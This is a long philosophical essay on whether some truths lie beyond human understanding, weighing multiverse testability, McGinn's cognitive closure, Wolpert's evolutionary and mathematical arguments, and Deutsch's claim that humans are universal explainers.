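If the argument works, strangeness does not count against a theory, but it hardly counts in favour of one either. Suppose ten rival theories are equally plausible, and nine are strange. If the truth is certain to be strange, the familiar theory is ruled out, and the chance of each of the others rises from 10% to about 11%. We still can't tell which of the nine is right. Strange theories are also easy to invent, and almost all of them would be false.

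### Untestable or ungraspable?

Ellis has a more serious objection. He says that other universes all lie beyond the horizon, too far away to have affected ours, so any claim about them is an extrapolation that nobody can prove wrong. A few versions of the multiverse might leave traces. For example, a collision with another bubble universe could have left a round warm or cool patch in the cosmic microwave background. But most versions predict no such traces, and Ellis doubts claims that any have been found. He calls the multiverse scientifically based philosophical speculation.

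Tegmark agrees that many multiverses may be untestable and that the reported traces are dubious, but says he would bet his life savings on a multiverse existing. He argues that parallel universes are predictions of theories rather than theories themselves, and that a theory is testable if at least one of its predictions is. For example, physicists take seriously what general relativity predicts about the inside of black holes, even though no one can observe it and report back, because so many of the theory's other predictions have proved correct.

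The comparison with black holes is weaker than it looks. General relativity's successful predictions come from the same equations as its account of black holes. But Ellis points out that inflation has many versions, not all of them eternal, and that observations do not single out the kind that produces a multiverse. Similarly, the successes of quantum mechanics fit interpretations with only one world. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine (2018), the other universe in many worlds is not a prediction in the usual scientific sense, but only a deduction from the hypothesis that the electron's other path is real too.

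Vilenkin cites a prediction that succeeded. The physicist Steven Weinberg had noted that too much dark energy, the energy of empty space, would stop galaxies from forming. Most observers in a multiverse should therefore find about as much dark energy as there was matter when galaxies formed, and in the late 1990s astronomers found roughly that amount. Ellis accepts the multiverse as a possible explanation, and perhaps the only scientific one available. But he says the calculation shows only that the idea is consistent, because it assumes that other universes exist. The calculation also depends on a way of counting observers, which the measure problem puts in doubt.

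In a letter to the journal Inference, one writer tries to persuade sceptics of the multiverse one step at a time. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, some galaxies are so remote that their light will never reach us, yet surely they exist. If so, the writer asks, why should the products of a separate big bang be any less real? The writer is right that something can exist without being observable. But we have good reason to believe in the remote galaxies, because the space we can see shows no sign of stopping at the horizon, whereas a separate big bang needs evidence of its own.

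All of these arguments are about whether the multiverse can be verified, and they would be just as strong or weak if everyone could picture it perfectly. Anyone can understand the claim that a diamond the size of a house lies a trillion trillion light years away, but no one will ever be able to test it. Conversely, laboratories constantly test quantum mechanics, but experts still disagree about what it means.

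Tegmark accuses critics of making two separate assumptions: that some observer could in principle see all of reality, and that reasonably well-informed people must feel they intuitively understand it. He attributes both to human arrogance. But Ellis makes neither assumption. He says that parallel universes may or may not exist and that the case is unproved, which is a point about what scientists are entitled to claim.

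Ellis's one complaint about how well anyone understands the multiverse is that it is "more a concept than a well-defined theory". He and Harlow argue about this in an exchange of letters, in which Ellis describes the proposals as a mixed collection of ideas, from space beyond the horizon to the idea that the universe is a simulation. If he is right, the remedy is for physicists to say more precisely what they mean, since a vague proposal would be just as vague to a more intelligent reader.

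## The argument that some truths are closed to human minds

None of the difficulties with the multiverse requires a permanent limit on human thought, but some philosophers argue that there must be such limits because of the nature of minds. Their usual example is consciousness rather than cosmology. Colin McGinn, who has argued for limits at the greatest length, remarks that the stranger parts of cosmology and quantum theory may lie just within what people can understand.

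McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) gives the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind. For example, armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic, but people are not. McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, but he thinks most closed problems are closed only to some minds.

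Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that the obstacle must lie in the thinker and not in the world. Our inability to observe what is past the cosmic horizon is not closure, because no other creature in our position could observe it either. The obstacle must also be complete, so that the thinker can never reach a true theory of the thing.

A property that is closed to a mind is still real, just as ultraviolet light was real before anyone could detect it. The mind may also notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a "Humean" mind, named after the philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of some earlier experience. Such a mind could not form the concept of a molecule, because nobody can perceive one. It could still notice that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, and wonder why. The physical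 world would always be mysterious to it, but only because of its own limits.

### Other routes to the same idea

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. The same question can be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. *Mysteries and Scandals* (Pérez, 2005) gives the example of a theorem of elementary geometry, which a person can solve but a cockroach cannot. Chomsky compares science to language learning. He holds that specific built-in properties of children's minds let them learn human languages but make other possible languages unlearnable. He suspects that a "science-forming faculty" both helps and restricts scientists in the same way.

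Chomsky, quoted in Murphy (2025), calls it a truism that our cognitive reach has limits. He considers this fortunate, because an intelligence without limits would have no internal structure. A learner needs some structure to generalize from examples. The numbers 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps are 1, 2 and 3. Infinitely many other rules also fit, so a learner that found them all equally natural could never choose one.

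The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this to every finite thinking system, whether or not it evolved. The structure of any such system restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". But a fixed structure can restrict a system a great deal or hardly at all. An adding machine can only add, while a general-purpose computer, whose parts are just as fixed, can run any program given enough time and memory. Fodor's argument does not rule out Boudry and colleagues' suggestion that animal minds may be like adding machines and human minds, with their language and tools, more like computers.

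Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, bases his argument on realism, the view that what exists does not depend on what anyone can think. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could talk about the world but would never understand general relativity. If they were the only people on Earth, relativity would still be true. Other beings could be as far beyond us as we are beyond these people. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), Nagel thinks people learn objective facts by detaching themselves from their own point of view, but can never detach themselves completely from their own natures.

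Nagel's case is hard to resist, but it only shows that closure is possible, as the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* (2016). Realism allows for features of the world that we cannot grasp, but it does not establish whether there are any, or which they are. Pessimists need a further argument to show that human minds are in fact closed to something.

### The argument from animals

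The argument they use most often compares us with other animals:

1. Every other species has limits on what it can understand, fixed by its biology.
2. Humans are a biological species.
3. So humans have such limits too.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because the first premise is about every species except ours. Changing it to "every species" would make the argument valid, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would then doubt the premise.

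The argument works better as an argument from analogy. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares it to one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways, such as having moons and getting light from the Sun. An argument like this can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously without proving it, but only if the similarity is relevant. For example, having a cover the same colour as a good book's is no reason to expect a book to be good.

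Human and monkey minds are similar in that both are products of biology, better suited to some tasks than to others. That similarity is clearly more relevant than the colour of a cover, but critics reply that the two kinds of mind also differ in an equally relevant way.

### Can people ask questions they could never answer?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that animals cannot understand the questions, let alone the answers. Monkeys do not wonder about electrons, so their position is different from that of people, who do wonder about consciousness.

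Dennett adds an argument, which Demircioglu quotes, about a library that contains every possible book. One of the books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in fewer than five hundred pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why people couldn't understand that book if they can in principle understand every English sentence.

Even the best book in the library might not be good enough. The library's best account of general relativity in words that a five-year-old knows, for example, would not enable anyone to calculate the orbit of Mercury. A longer book could introduce new words, but the reader would still have to form the concepts that go with them, and the dispute is about whether people can always do so. The fact that people can produce endlessly many sentences does not settle this, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the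 even numbers leave out seven. Chomsky (2014), a leading pessimist, himself stresses in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that language use is innovative without bounds.

*Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) details a more ambitious objection from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Someone who doesn't understand "John loves Mary" doesn't understand "Does John love Mary?" either. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" would answer it, truly or falsely, and that "yes" would not. Kriegel concludes that a question's possible answers define it, so anyone who understands a question can understand its possible answers, including the true one. If we could form no idea of what would solve the problem of consciousness, we would not understand the problem.

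Kriegel objects only to the claim that our concepts let us state the problem of consciousness but could never let us state the solution. He still thinks that we have no clue about consciousness, and that we don't know why we have none.

Demircioglu replied to him in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*. Bevandić reports that Demircioglu offers several cases in which a person seems to understand a question but cannot understand the answer. A child can ask where something is, even if the full answer involves the theory of relativity. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red. Someone who knows only kilograms and can count only to ten can ask what John weighs, although the answer is 68.

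Kriegel could say that these people only partly understand their questions, but inquiry often begins that way. People wondered why the Sun shines long before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion. They knew what the answer had to explain but not what it would be. If that counts as understanding the question, then understanding a question does not guarantee a grasp of the answer. If it doesn't count, we may not understand the question about consciousness, and Kriegel's argument does not show that we could answer it. People did eventually form the concept of fusion, so the Sun is not an example of closure, but it does show that being able to ask a question is a poor guide to being able to answer it.

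### Closure that has nothing to do with questions

In a second reply, which also applies to Dennett, Demircioglu distinguishes linguistic closure, in which a mind is closed to a property because it cannot understand questions about it, from non-linguistic closure, which does not depend on understanding questions. Many animals cannot see red, and being able to ask about red would not change this. Dogs recognise smells that people miss, and they do it without asking anything. Some animals are therefore closed to certain properties whether or not they can ask questions. Humans resemble those animals, so humans may be closed to some properties in the same way.

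This version avoids the objection because it doesn't depend on our ability to ask questions, but it supports a weaker conclusion. These examples involve perception, and people regularly build theories of things they cannot perceive. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, yet physicists can measure its wavelength and doctors can explain how it burns skin. The revised argument makes it plausible that no one will ever know how a bat's sonar feels to the bat, but it gives much less reason to think that there is some theory we can't grasp. Demircioglu notes that McGinn leaves it unclear which kind of closure he has in mind for consciousness.

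David Wolpert, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests another response to Dennett's objection. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that a single-celled paramecium cannot understand our questions and has no concept of a question. To us, questions and answers seem indispensable for understanding anything. Wolpert asks whether we lack other, equally basic mental tools as completely as the paramecium lacks questions. There is no direct evidence that such tools exist, but Dennett's objection is reassuring only if a mind needs no such tool beyond the ability to ask questions.

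### The cost of thinking

Wolpert also has an evolutionary reason to expect limits. Brains use more energy for their weight than any other organ except the heart and liver. Complicated abilities such as sight and hearing are common among animals, but a high level of abstract thought has been extremely rare in the history of life. The simplest explanation, he thinks, is that its disadvantages usually outweigh its benefits. Natural selection should therefore have left our ancestors with the minimum they needed to live as social omnivores in Africa. He cites the limit on working memory, about seven separate items, as a sign of how little that was.

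So if a complete science requires a mental ability that neither helped those ancestors nor was a side effect of one that did, we should expect not to have it.

This reasoning is sound if a complete science requires such an ability. But the skills that people used for tracking animals, planning and talking may be enough when people combine them and write things down. The argument would also have led to wrong predictions in the past. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time or the wavefunctions of quantum mechanics. Human biology has changed little since then, and physicists now use both.

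Wolpert acknowledges the chasm between the skills needed to avoid a lion and those needed to develop particle physics. He suggests that a feedback loop produced it, in which language and tools extended what people could think, and people who could think more made better tools. But he suspects that the loop enlarged abilities our ancestors already had without adding any new kinds. In that case, the chasm may be a "small divot" compared with everything we will never know.

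Some truths may be closed to human minds, but the amount of energy brain tissue needs no longer supports this conclusion. That need limits what a brain can do unaided, but it doesn't show whether a brain with writing, mathematics and computers can do something new in kind.

Optimists have drawn the opposite conclusion from evolution. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, argues that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. At most, this is true of the parts of the world that affected survival, such as weather and prey.

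### Counting the other species

Wolpert adds a statistical argument. Every one of the billions of other species that have ever lived lacks some of the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, because there are parts of human science that none of its members could understand. Our own species is the only one whose status is unknown. By a rule like Laplace's law of succession, he says, it is overwhelmingly likely that we lack some of these abilities too. He calls the argument crude and does not work it through, but the calculation is short.

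Suppose that some unknown fraction *p* of species are deficient, that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with, and that each species is an independent draw. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* species in a row are all deficient is *p*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance that *n* + 1 species in a row are deficient is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next species is deficient when the first *n* were:

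(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After one deficient species, the chance that the next is deficient is 2/3. After ten, it is 11/12. After a billion, the chance that the next is an exception is about one in a billion.

Species are not independent draws, since they inherit their brains from common ancestors. If a thousand bat species can't do trigonometry, that is closer to one observation than to a thousand. Allowing for this would make *n* much smaller, but it could still be large.

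A more serious problem is that humans are not just the next species in the sample. We single them out because they built a science, which is relevant to whether they are deficient. None of the other *n* species built one, so by the same rule the chance that the next species would is only 1/(*n* + 2). Anyone who treated humans as just the next species would have to be almost certain that they have no science.

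We can include the fact that humans built a science in the calculation. Before we know anything that sets humans apart, the chance that they are an exception is 1/(*n* + 2). Suppose that an exceptional species would certainly build a science, and that a deficient one would do so with the probability the rule gives, 1/(*n* + 2). Then the chance that a species is exceptional and builds a science is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that it is deficient and builds one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × 1/(*n* + 2), which is almost the same when *n* is large. So including this fact lowers the chance that humans are deficient from near certainty to about one half.

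A simpler method gives the same answer. To find out whether species that build sciences are deficient, we should look at other species that have built one. There are none, so *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2. The rule always gives 1/2 when there is no data, so the figure is not an estimate of anything.

This removes Wolpert's evidence that human understanding is limited, but it does not show that we can understand everything. Optimists would have to show that a species with science differs from other species in kind and not only in degree. For instance, it could be what David Deutsch calls a universal explainer, able in principle to understand any explanation that any being can.

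### McGinn's direct argument

The comparison with animals could never tell us which truths are beyond us. McGinn has a separate argument that one particular truth is. He takes it that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness. He then argues that we cannot form a concept of P:

1. People could discover P only by examining their own consciousness or by studying the brain.
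2. Examining consciousness reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
3. Observing the brain reveals only spatial properties, and no spatial property could explain consciousness.
4. When scientists go beyond what they observe, they introduce concepts of the same general kind, as they arrived at the concept of a molecule by thinking of very small objects.
5. So neither route leads to P.

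McGinn does not think P is complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so the explanation may be simpler than many that people already understand. He expects that even more intelligent descendants with larger brains would be just as stumped if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

The fourth step looks false. Pérez points out that physicists did not arrive at concepts such as energy and spin by analogy with things in space. If physics could go beyond everyday concepts, McGinn needs to explain why a science of the mind could not.

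The third step causes trouble for McGinn's position. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioglu argues that if no spatial property could explain consciousness, P cannot be spatial. But McGinn wants a natural explanation, so he rejects Descartes's theory that the mind is a non-spatial substance. A non-spatial property of the brain seems no more natural than such a substance.

Vlerick and Boudry think that the argument confuses representational access with an intuitive sense of understanding. McGinn wants to show that people can never produce the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence, they say, is that people cannot make intuitive sense of the problem. In a later book he writes that the head spins and no explanation suggests itself. But quantum mechanics baffles people who use it successfully, and people once felt that they understood the false theory that the Sun went round the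 Earth. So a sense of understanding, or the lack of one, is little evidence of whether a true theory is within reach. Marzęda (2021) likewise concludes that the problem rests on an equivocation.

The charge is partly fair, because McGinn's third step does depend on intuition. He supports it by asking readers to imagine something observable in the brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts that they will fail. Even if they do, a property might explain consciousness without seeming to. But his other steps are about how people form concepts, which would limit the theories they could build, whatever their intuitions about those theories.

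McGinn could also say that he is asking for an explanation, not just an accurate description. Suppose scientists found equations that predicted every detail of a person's experience from a brain scan. They would have represented the connection between brain and mind, but someone could still ask why it holds. So people might be able to represent a thing and still be closed to its explanation. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

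### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues think that science is more likely to take more effort with each advance than to reach a point where further advances are impossible, as talk of closure suggests it will. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, complained that every advance in science made the task harder.

They expect a swamp because people keep finding new ways to extend their minds. X-ray film and Geiger counters turn things we cannot perceive into things we can, and mathematics and writing similarly extend what we can think about. Familiar ideas help people grasp unfamiliar ones, which then become familiar in turn. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from the top of a high mountain. Two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford used the planets to explain the atom. His picture was wrong in important ways, but it helped physicists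 reach a better one.

Boudry and colleagues say that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, since there is no limit to how people might combine such aids. To show that something will always be a mystery, the pessimists would have to show that no combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring us any closer to understanding it.

That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who says that people will never solve a particular problem, but it is less fair to make of someone who thinks only that some truths are probably beyond human reach. Optimists cannot show that some combination of aids would work for every truth, either.

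Rising difficulty could also stop people as surely as a fixed limit on what they can understand. Suppose that each discovery takes twice the resources of the one before. If the first takes one unit, ten discoveries take 1,023 units and twenty take about a million. Doubling the total a civilisation has used so far would yield only about one more discovery. It would have to stop somewhere, and most truths might lie beyond that point. This would not count as cognitive closure, because people would run out of money or energy, not the ability to form concepts.

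### What could count as evidence

People have failed for centuries to explain consciousness. McGinn calls this failure suggestive but scarcely conclusive evidence that the explanation is closed to human minds. The problem could also be merely difficult, or people could need better instruments or have framed the question badly. Pérez notes that some old philosophical questions, such as what matter is made of, now have scientific answers.

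It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a truth is closed to human minds. Boudry and colleagues find something paradoxical in the attempt. To prove that we can never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works, and why the mind cannot understand consciousness. But if his theory is right, he cannot know that much about consciousness.

But people can sometimes prove that a thing is out of reach without reaching it. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. His proof relied on an exact description of the lengths those tools can construct. Nobody has such an exact description of how people form concepts, but if psychologists ever produced one, a similar proof might become possible.

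According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), Chomsky regards convergence among scientists as a key sign of a science-forming faculty. Subjects that people argue about for centuries without coming to agree might then lie outside its range. But scientists may also come to agree because they are studying the same world, and they may fail to agree because no experiment can decide between their theories, as with the interpretations of quantum mechanics.

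Better evidence would have to come from another kind of mind. We know rats can't grasp trigonometry because we understand it ourselves and can see that no amount of training gives them any idea of it. Nobody can yet study us in the same way. Wolpert hopes someone will, and suggests asking extraterrestrials, or whatever people or machines eventually succeed us.

Suppose such a mind had a theory of consciousness that made surprising predictions, and these always proved correct when people checked them. Suppose also that it spent decades trying to teach people the theory, with every aid either side could think of, and that no one ever learned to apply it to a new case, though other minds of the teacher's kind learned it easily. That would be far stronger evidence of closure than anything we have now. An optimist could still say that a better teacher might have succeeded, but someone could say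 the same about a failure to teach rats trigonometry.

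## The argument that human minds can understand anything

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks a good enough teacher could always succeed, because people are universal explainers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he replies to Rees, who had compared us to chimpanzees faced with quantum theory. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or too small, Deutsch answers that computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means that we could never understand some things, whatever machines we had, Deutsch thinks the claim is no better than a belief in the supernatural.

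Deutsch explained his reasons in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His hardware argument is that the human brain can run any program, limited only by its speed and memory, and that people can extend both as far as any other being can. His software argument addresses whether some other mind could have concepts that no amount of extra hardware would give us.

### What a clerk can compute

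The idea that one machine can run any program comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. Imagine a clerk with a long strip of paper divided into squares, a pencil, an eraser and a card of rules. The clerk looks at one square at a time, and the card says what to write there and where to go next. One very simple card has two rules, and the clerk starts at the right-hand end of a row of 1s and 0s:

- If the square contains a 1, change it to 0 and move one square to the left.
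- If the square contains a 0 or is empty, write a 1 and stop.

If the strip reads 1011, the clerk changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the next 0 to a 1, and stops. The strip now reads 1100. In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve, so the clerk has added one. The same card works for whole numbers of any length.

With longer cards, the clerk can multiply numbers, sort names or play chess. Turing discovered that a single card can replace all the others. The clerk copies the rules from any other card onto the strip in code, then follows the universal card's rules for looking them up and carrying them out. Mathematicians have found universal cards with fewer than thirty rules. A system is Turing complete if it can do everything a clerk with a universal card could do, given unlimited time and paper.

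Ordinary computers are Turing complete, apart from their limited memory. So are people, as Deutsch points out in Sana's 2025 podcast *David Deutsch*, because they can work through the steps of a universal machine by mental arithmetic. They are just slower, and would need decades to do what a computer does in a second.

To apply this to other minds, Deutsch also needs the principle that a universal computer can simulate every physical process, as Nielsen states it in *Interesting problems*. An alien's brain is a physical process, so a computer could simulate it. Deutsch stresses that the principle is a claim about physics and could be false. He says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that he has proved it, assuming quantum theory is true. If the principle holds, aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers could not compute anything that ours can't.

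Patel asked whether a limited supply of matter would eventually stop people from adding memory. Deutsch replied that any such limit would come from the universe, not from the design of our brains. It would therefore apply to every other mind too, and he claims only that no other mind can understand more than we can.

### Attaching an organ of insight

Rees could reply that the aliens have a special organ of insight. Deutsch says such an organ could only be another computer. It would affect the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would have the same effect. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, who can feel love after surgeons attach a replacement. People could acquire any organ of insight in the same way, and then no concept would be beyond their understanding.

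The problem with this argument is that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it computes. The clerk who turned 1011 into 1100 may not know that the marks are numbers. Given a chess program on the card and enough time, the clerk could beat a grandmaster without knowing that the marks stood for a game. If the clerk simulated an alien physicist, the strip might eventually contain the alien's best theory, but the clerk would not understand it.

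The philosopher John Searle told a similar story about a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows a rule book so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand language just by running a program. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk considers whether this argument still applies to AI. Some of Searle's critics say that the man, the book and the room understand Chinese together. Even if they do, the man himself still doesn't understand it, and Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand.

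Deutsch accepts that calculating is not the same as understanding. He tells Sana that adding 357 to 753 in his head is mindless. He gives a second example from quantum computing, a field he helped to found. Grover's algorithm would let a quantum computer search an unsorted list of a million entries in about 800 steps. Deutsch can follow the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but he admits that he has no intuition of why it does.

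He also says that a chess engine, a language model and a human mind need the same kind of hardware and differ only in their programs. He told Patel that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So Turing completeness cannot be what makes people universal explainers, because an old laptop with only a spreadsheet on it is also Turing complete and cannot explain anything.

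The argument therefore depends on the human program, which Deutsch says nobody understands even in principle. In *The Deutsch Files III*, he says that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the same range of thought as a person, without a theory of what it is. The same must be true of human general intelligence. Although he has a proof about computers, his claim about people is only a conjecture.

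Deutsch bases the conjecture on a comparison between thought and evolution. Natural selection changes a species in small steps, and the animals have to survive each one. It could never produce a defence against asteroids, because asteroids strike too rarely for animals to benefit from the early steps. An engineer driving to work, by contrast, can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building a plane. Deutsch told Naval that by universality he means people's ability to reach any idea and criticise it.

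The engineer's freedom makes human thought different in kind from evolution. But the example only shows that people can move freely among the ideas they are able to form. A pessimist like McGinn would agree, but would add that there are some ideas people cannot form.

The charge that pessimists believe in the supernatural is weaker. Deutsch, like Boudry and colleagues, wants them to show why something must stay a mystery. But no rat can understand trigonometry, and neither trigonometry nor the people who understand it are supernatural. Someone who suspects that something is beyond humans in the same way needs evidence, but does not have to believe in the supernatural.

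### Would the extended person still be human?

If surgeons attached an organ of insight to a person, it could give them a concept that no one had before. Unlike a clerk's copying out of symbols, the device would change what the person could think. It is less clear that this would show the concept had been open to humans all along, because McGinn defined closure by the ways a type of mind forms concepts, and the surgeons would have added a new way.

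Deutsch's own example of the ape shows the problem. If humans can understand every concept because they could be rebuilt to do so, the same is true of apes. Apes could come to understand quantum theory if surgeons could install a human mind in an ape's brain. But nobody would conclude that apes can understand it now, or that Rees was wrong to say they can't.

Unlike apes, people could rebuild their own brains. But to build an organ for a concept they lacked, they would have to know which signals it should send. They might copy one from an alien's brain or find the right design by trial and error. If they added to their brains gradually and remembered their earlier lives, it would be natural to call them the same people, just as an adult who learns calculus is the same person as the child who couldn't count. The argument makes it plausible that our successors could understand anything that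 any mind can, but it shows little about people with their current brains beyond what they can do with pencil and paper.

### Adults who struggle to read

Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked how humans can be universal explainers if those people could never understand quantum computing.

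The survey's own report was less bleak. It said that many people at the lowest level could do simple tasks of this kind, and that a quarter of the group were immigrants who might still have been learning English. Even so, some adults could not do these tasks.

Deutsch accepts that brain damage can prevent a person from learning such things, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for hardware to be the reason. He compares them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and then learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, people who cannot read a licence are in something like a different culture and would have to learn far more than what the words mean.

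Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait, perhaps in their appearance, that makes adoptive parents treat them alike without realising it. Patel pointed out that researchers have never found such a trait. Deutsch's reply is poor by his own standards, because an unknown trait could explain almost any result.

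But the twins' scores do not settle the matter for Patel. They suggest that genes affect how easily people learn in their existing schools and families, but twins who both learn slowly may still learn. Testing whether there was a limit to what they could learn would require giving them years of patient teaching and strong reasons to want it, which hardly any adults with poor literacy get.

Deutsch could answer Patel's objection by making the weaker claim that some human minds are universal. But if people differ in what they could ever understand, and not just in how long it takes them, then the ability to explain has more than one level, and the cleverest humans may not have the highest.

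### Does explaining come in degrees?

Patel gave another example, a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door. It has never seen another cat do this, so it seems to have guessed how the door works and tested the guess. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, people might have a larger but still limited one.

Deutsch denies that the cat is creative. He says its genes contain an extremely sophisticated program for climbing and jumping in places it has never seen, and another cat in the same situation would do the same thing. Animals can't tell a story around a campfire, though they can do many things that are more complicated. Patel found it hard to imagine how cats could have inherited the knowledge that pulling down a metal bar opens a wooden door. Unless some test can distinguish a flexible instinct from a small amount of creativity, the disagreement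 is partly about words.

Computation does have a threshold like the one Deutsch has in mind. The card for adding one is not universal, and neither are most slightly longer cards. Once a card is universal, further rules can make the clerk faster but can't make any new result computable. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain arrived in a similar jump, though in *The Beginning of Infinity* he allows that there could be levels in between and only tentatively assumes there are none.

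Technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, which is awkward for Deutsch's argument. He tells Sana that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to explain things, since they could not have made their tools otherwise. He thinks the ability evolved to help people learn customs, by working out what others were trying to do, and that they very rarely used it to improve anything. This could answer Wolpert's argument from evolution, since an ability that evolved for one purpose can have much wider uses. But if the ability grew gradually, that would explain the slow progress more simply.

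### Truths that a system cannot prove

Wolpert also draws arguments for limits from mathematics. The first starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough that the clerk could check a proof. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved this statement, it would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it does not prove the statement, which is therefore true.

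Mathematicians can add the missing statement as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system has an unprovable statement of its own, and so on without end. Wolpert imagines that our universe is a simulation run by aliens who reason in a system further along this sequence. He says the aliens could prove things that we could not, however we extended our brains.

But people can also build stronger systems. Anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that his statement is true, provided that the system proves only truths, and can add it to the axioms. Having a stronger system also doesn't always make a mind wiser. If the original system is consistent, it would stay consistent if someone added the denial of Gödel's statement instead. The new system would prove things that the original could not, but some of them would be false. The aliens would need a way of knowing which axioms are true, and Wolpert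 simply assumes that they have one.

People can understand a statement they can't prove. Deutsch told Patel to suppose that the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could compute. Physicists would write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they would still understand the law. Wolpert himself says later in his essay that other limits concern him more than Gödel's kind, because with Gödel's kind we can describe what we are missing.

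### Machines with oracles

His second argument is about problems that no computer can solve. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a program that always got this right. They could use it to build a contrary program, which reads the text of any program, finds out whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible. So no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

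Computer scientists call an imaginary device that gives the right answer an oracle. A computer connected to an oracle could solve the halting problem for ordinary computers, but not for computers with the same oracle. That would take a stronger oracle, and the same limit applies to each stronger oracle in turn. Wolpert argues that whatever oracles our minds had access to, there could be minds with better ones.

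Such minds may not be physically possible. Deutsch says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that nothing in the universe can compute more than our computers can, unless quantum theory is wrong. Wolpert mentions proposals for more powerful machines, including computers on rockets travelling at close to the speed of light, but nobody has built one. He also describes a series of oracles that only save time. Nobody has proved that each level improves on the one below, and Deutsch already accepts that minds can differ in speed.

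If halting oracles did exist, people could consult them like any other machine, but would get answers without explanations. For example, a program could search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. If an oracle reported that the program never stops, we would know that every such number is the sum of two primes, but not why. Aliens with the oracle would know more truths than we do, but might not understand more.

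### Mathematics without symbols

Wolpert's remaining argument is harder to answer. Every proof and law of physics people have written down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so is everything we say in human language. Wolpert doubts that the form of our conversations happens to suit all of reality, and compares us to ants who think they can express the rules of the universe in scent trails. He wonders about proofs that are infinitely long, or that extend in several dimensions instead of along a line. Mathematicians have studied some infinite systems of logic, but always by describing them in finite strings. In his view, these descriptions only point to the infinite systems, as the barnacles' calculations pointed to a third dimension.

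Finite strings cannot describe everything. In principle someone could list them all, starting with the shortest, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every infinite decimal. Any such list will miss a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. There are therefore more infinite decimals than finite strings, and most infinite decimals have no description of their own. Yet people understand what an infinite decimal is, and can prove things about all of them at once. Physicists have not needed an indescribable one so far, since every measurement has a finite number of digits.

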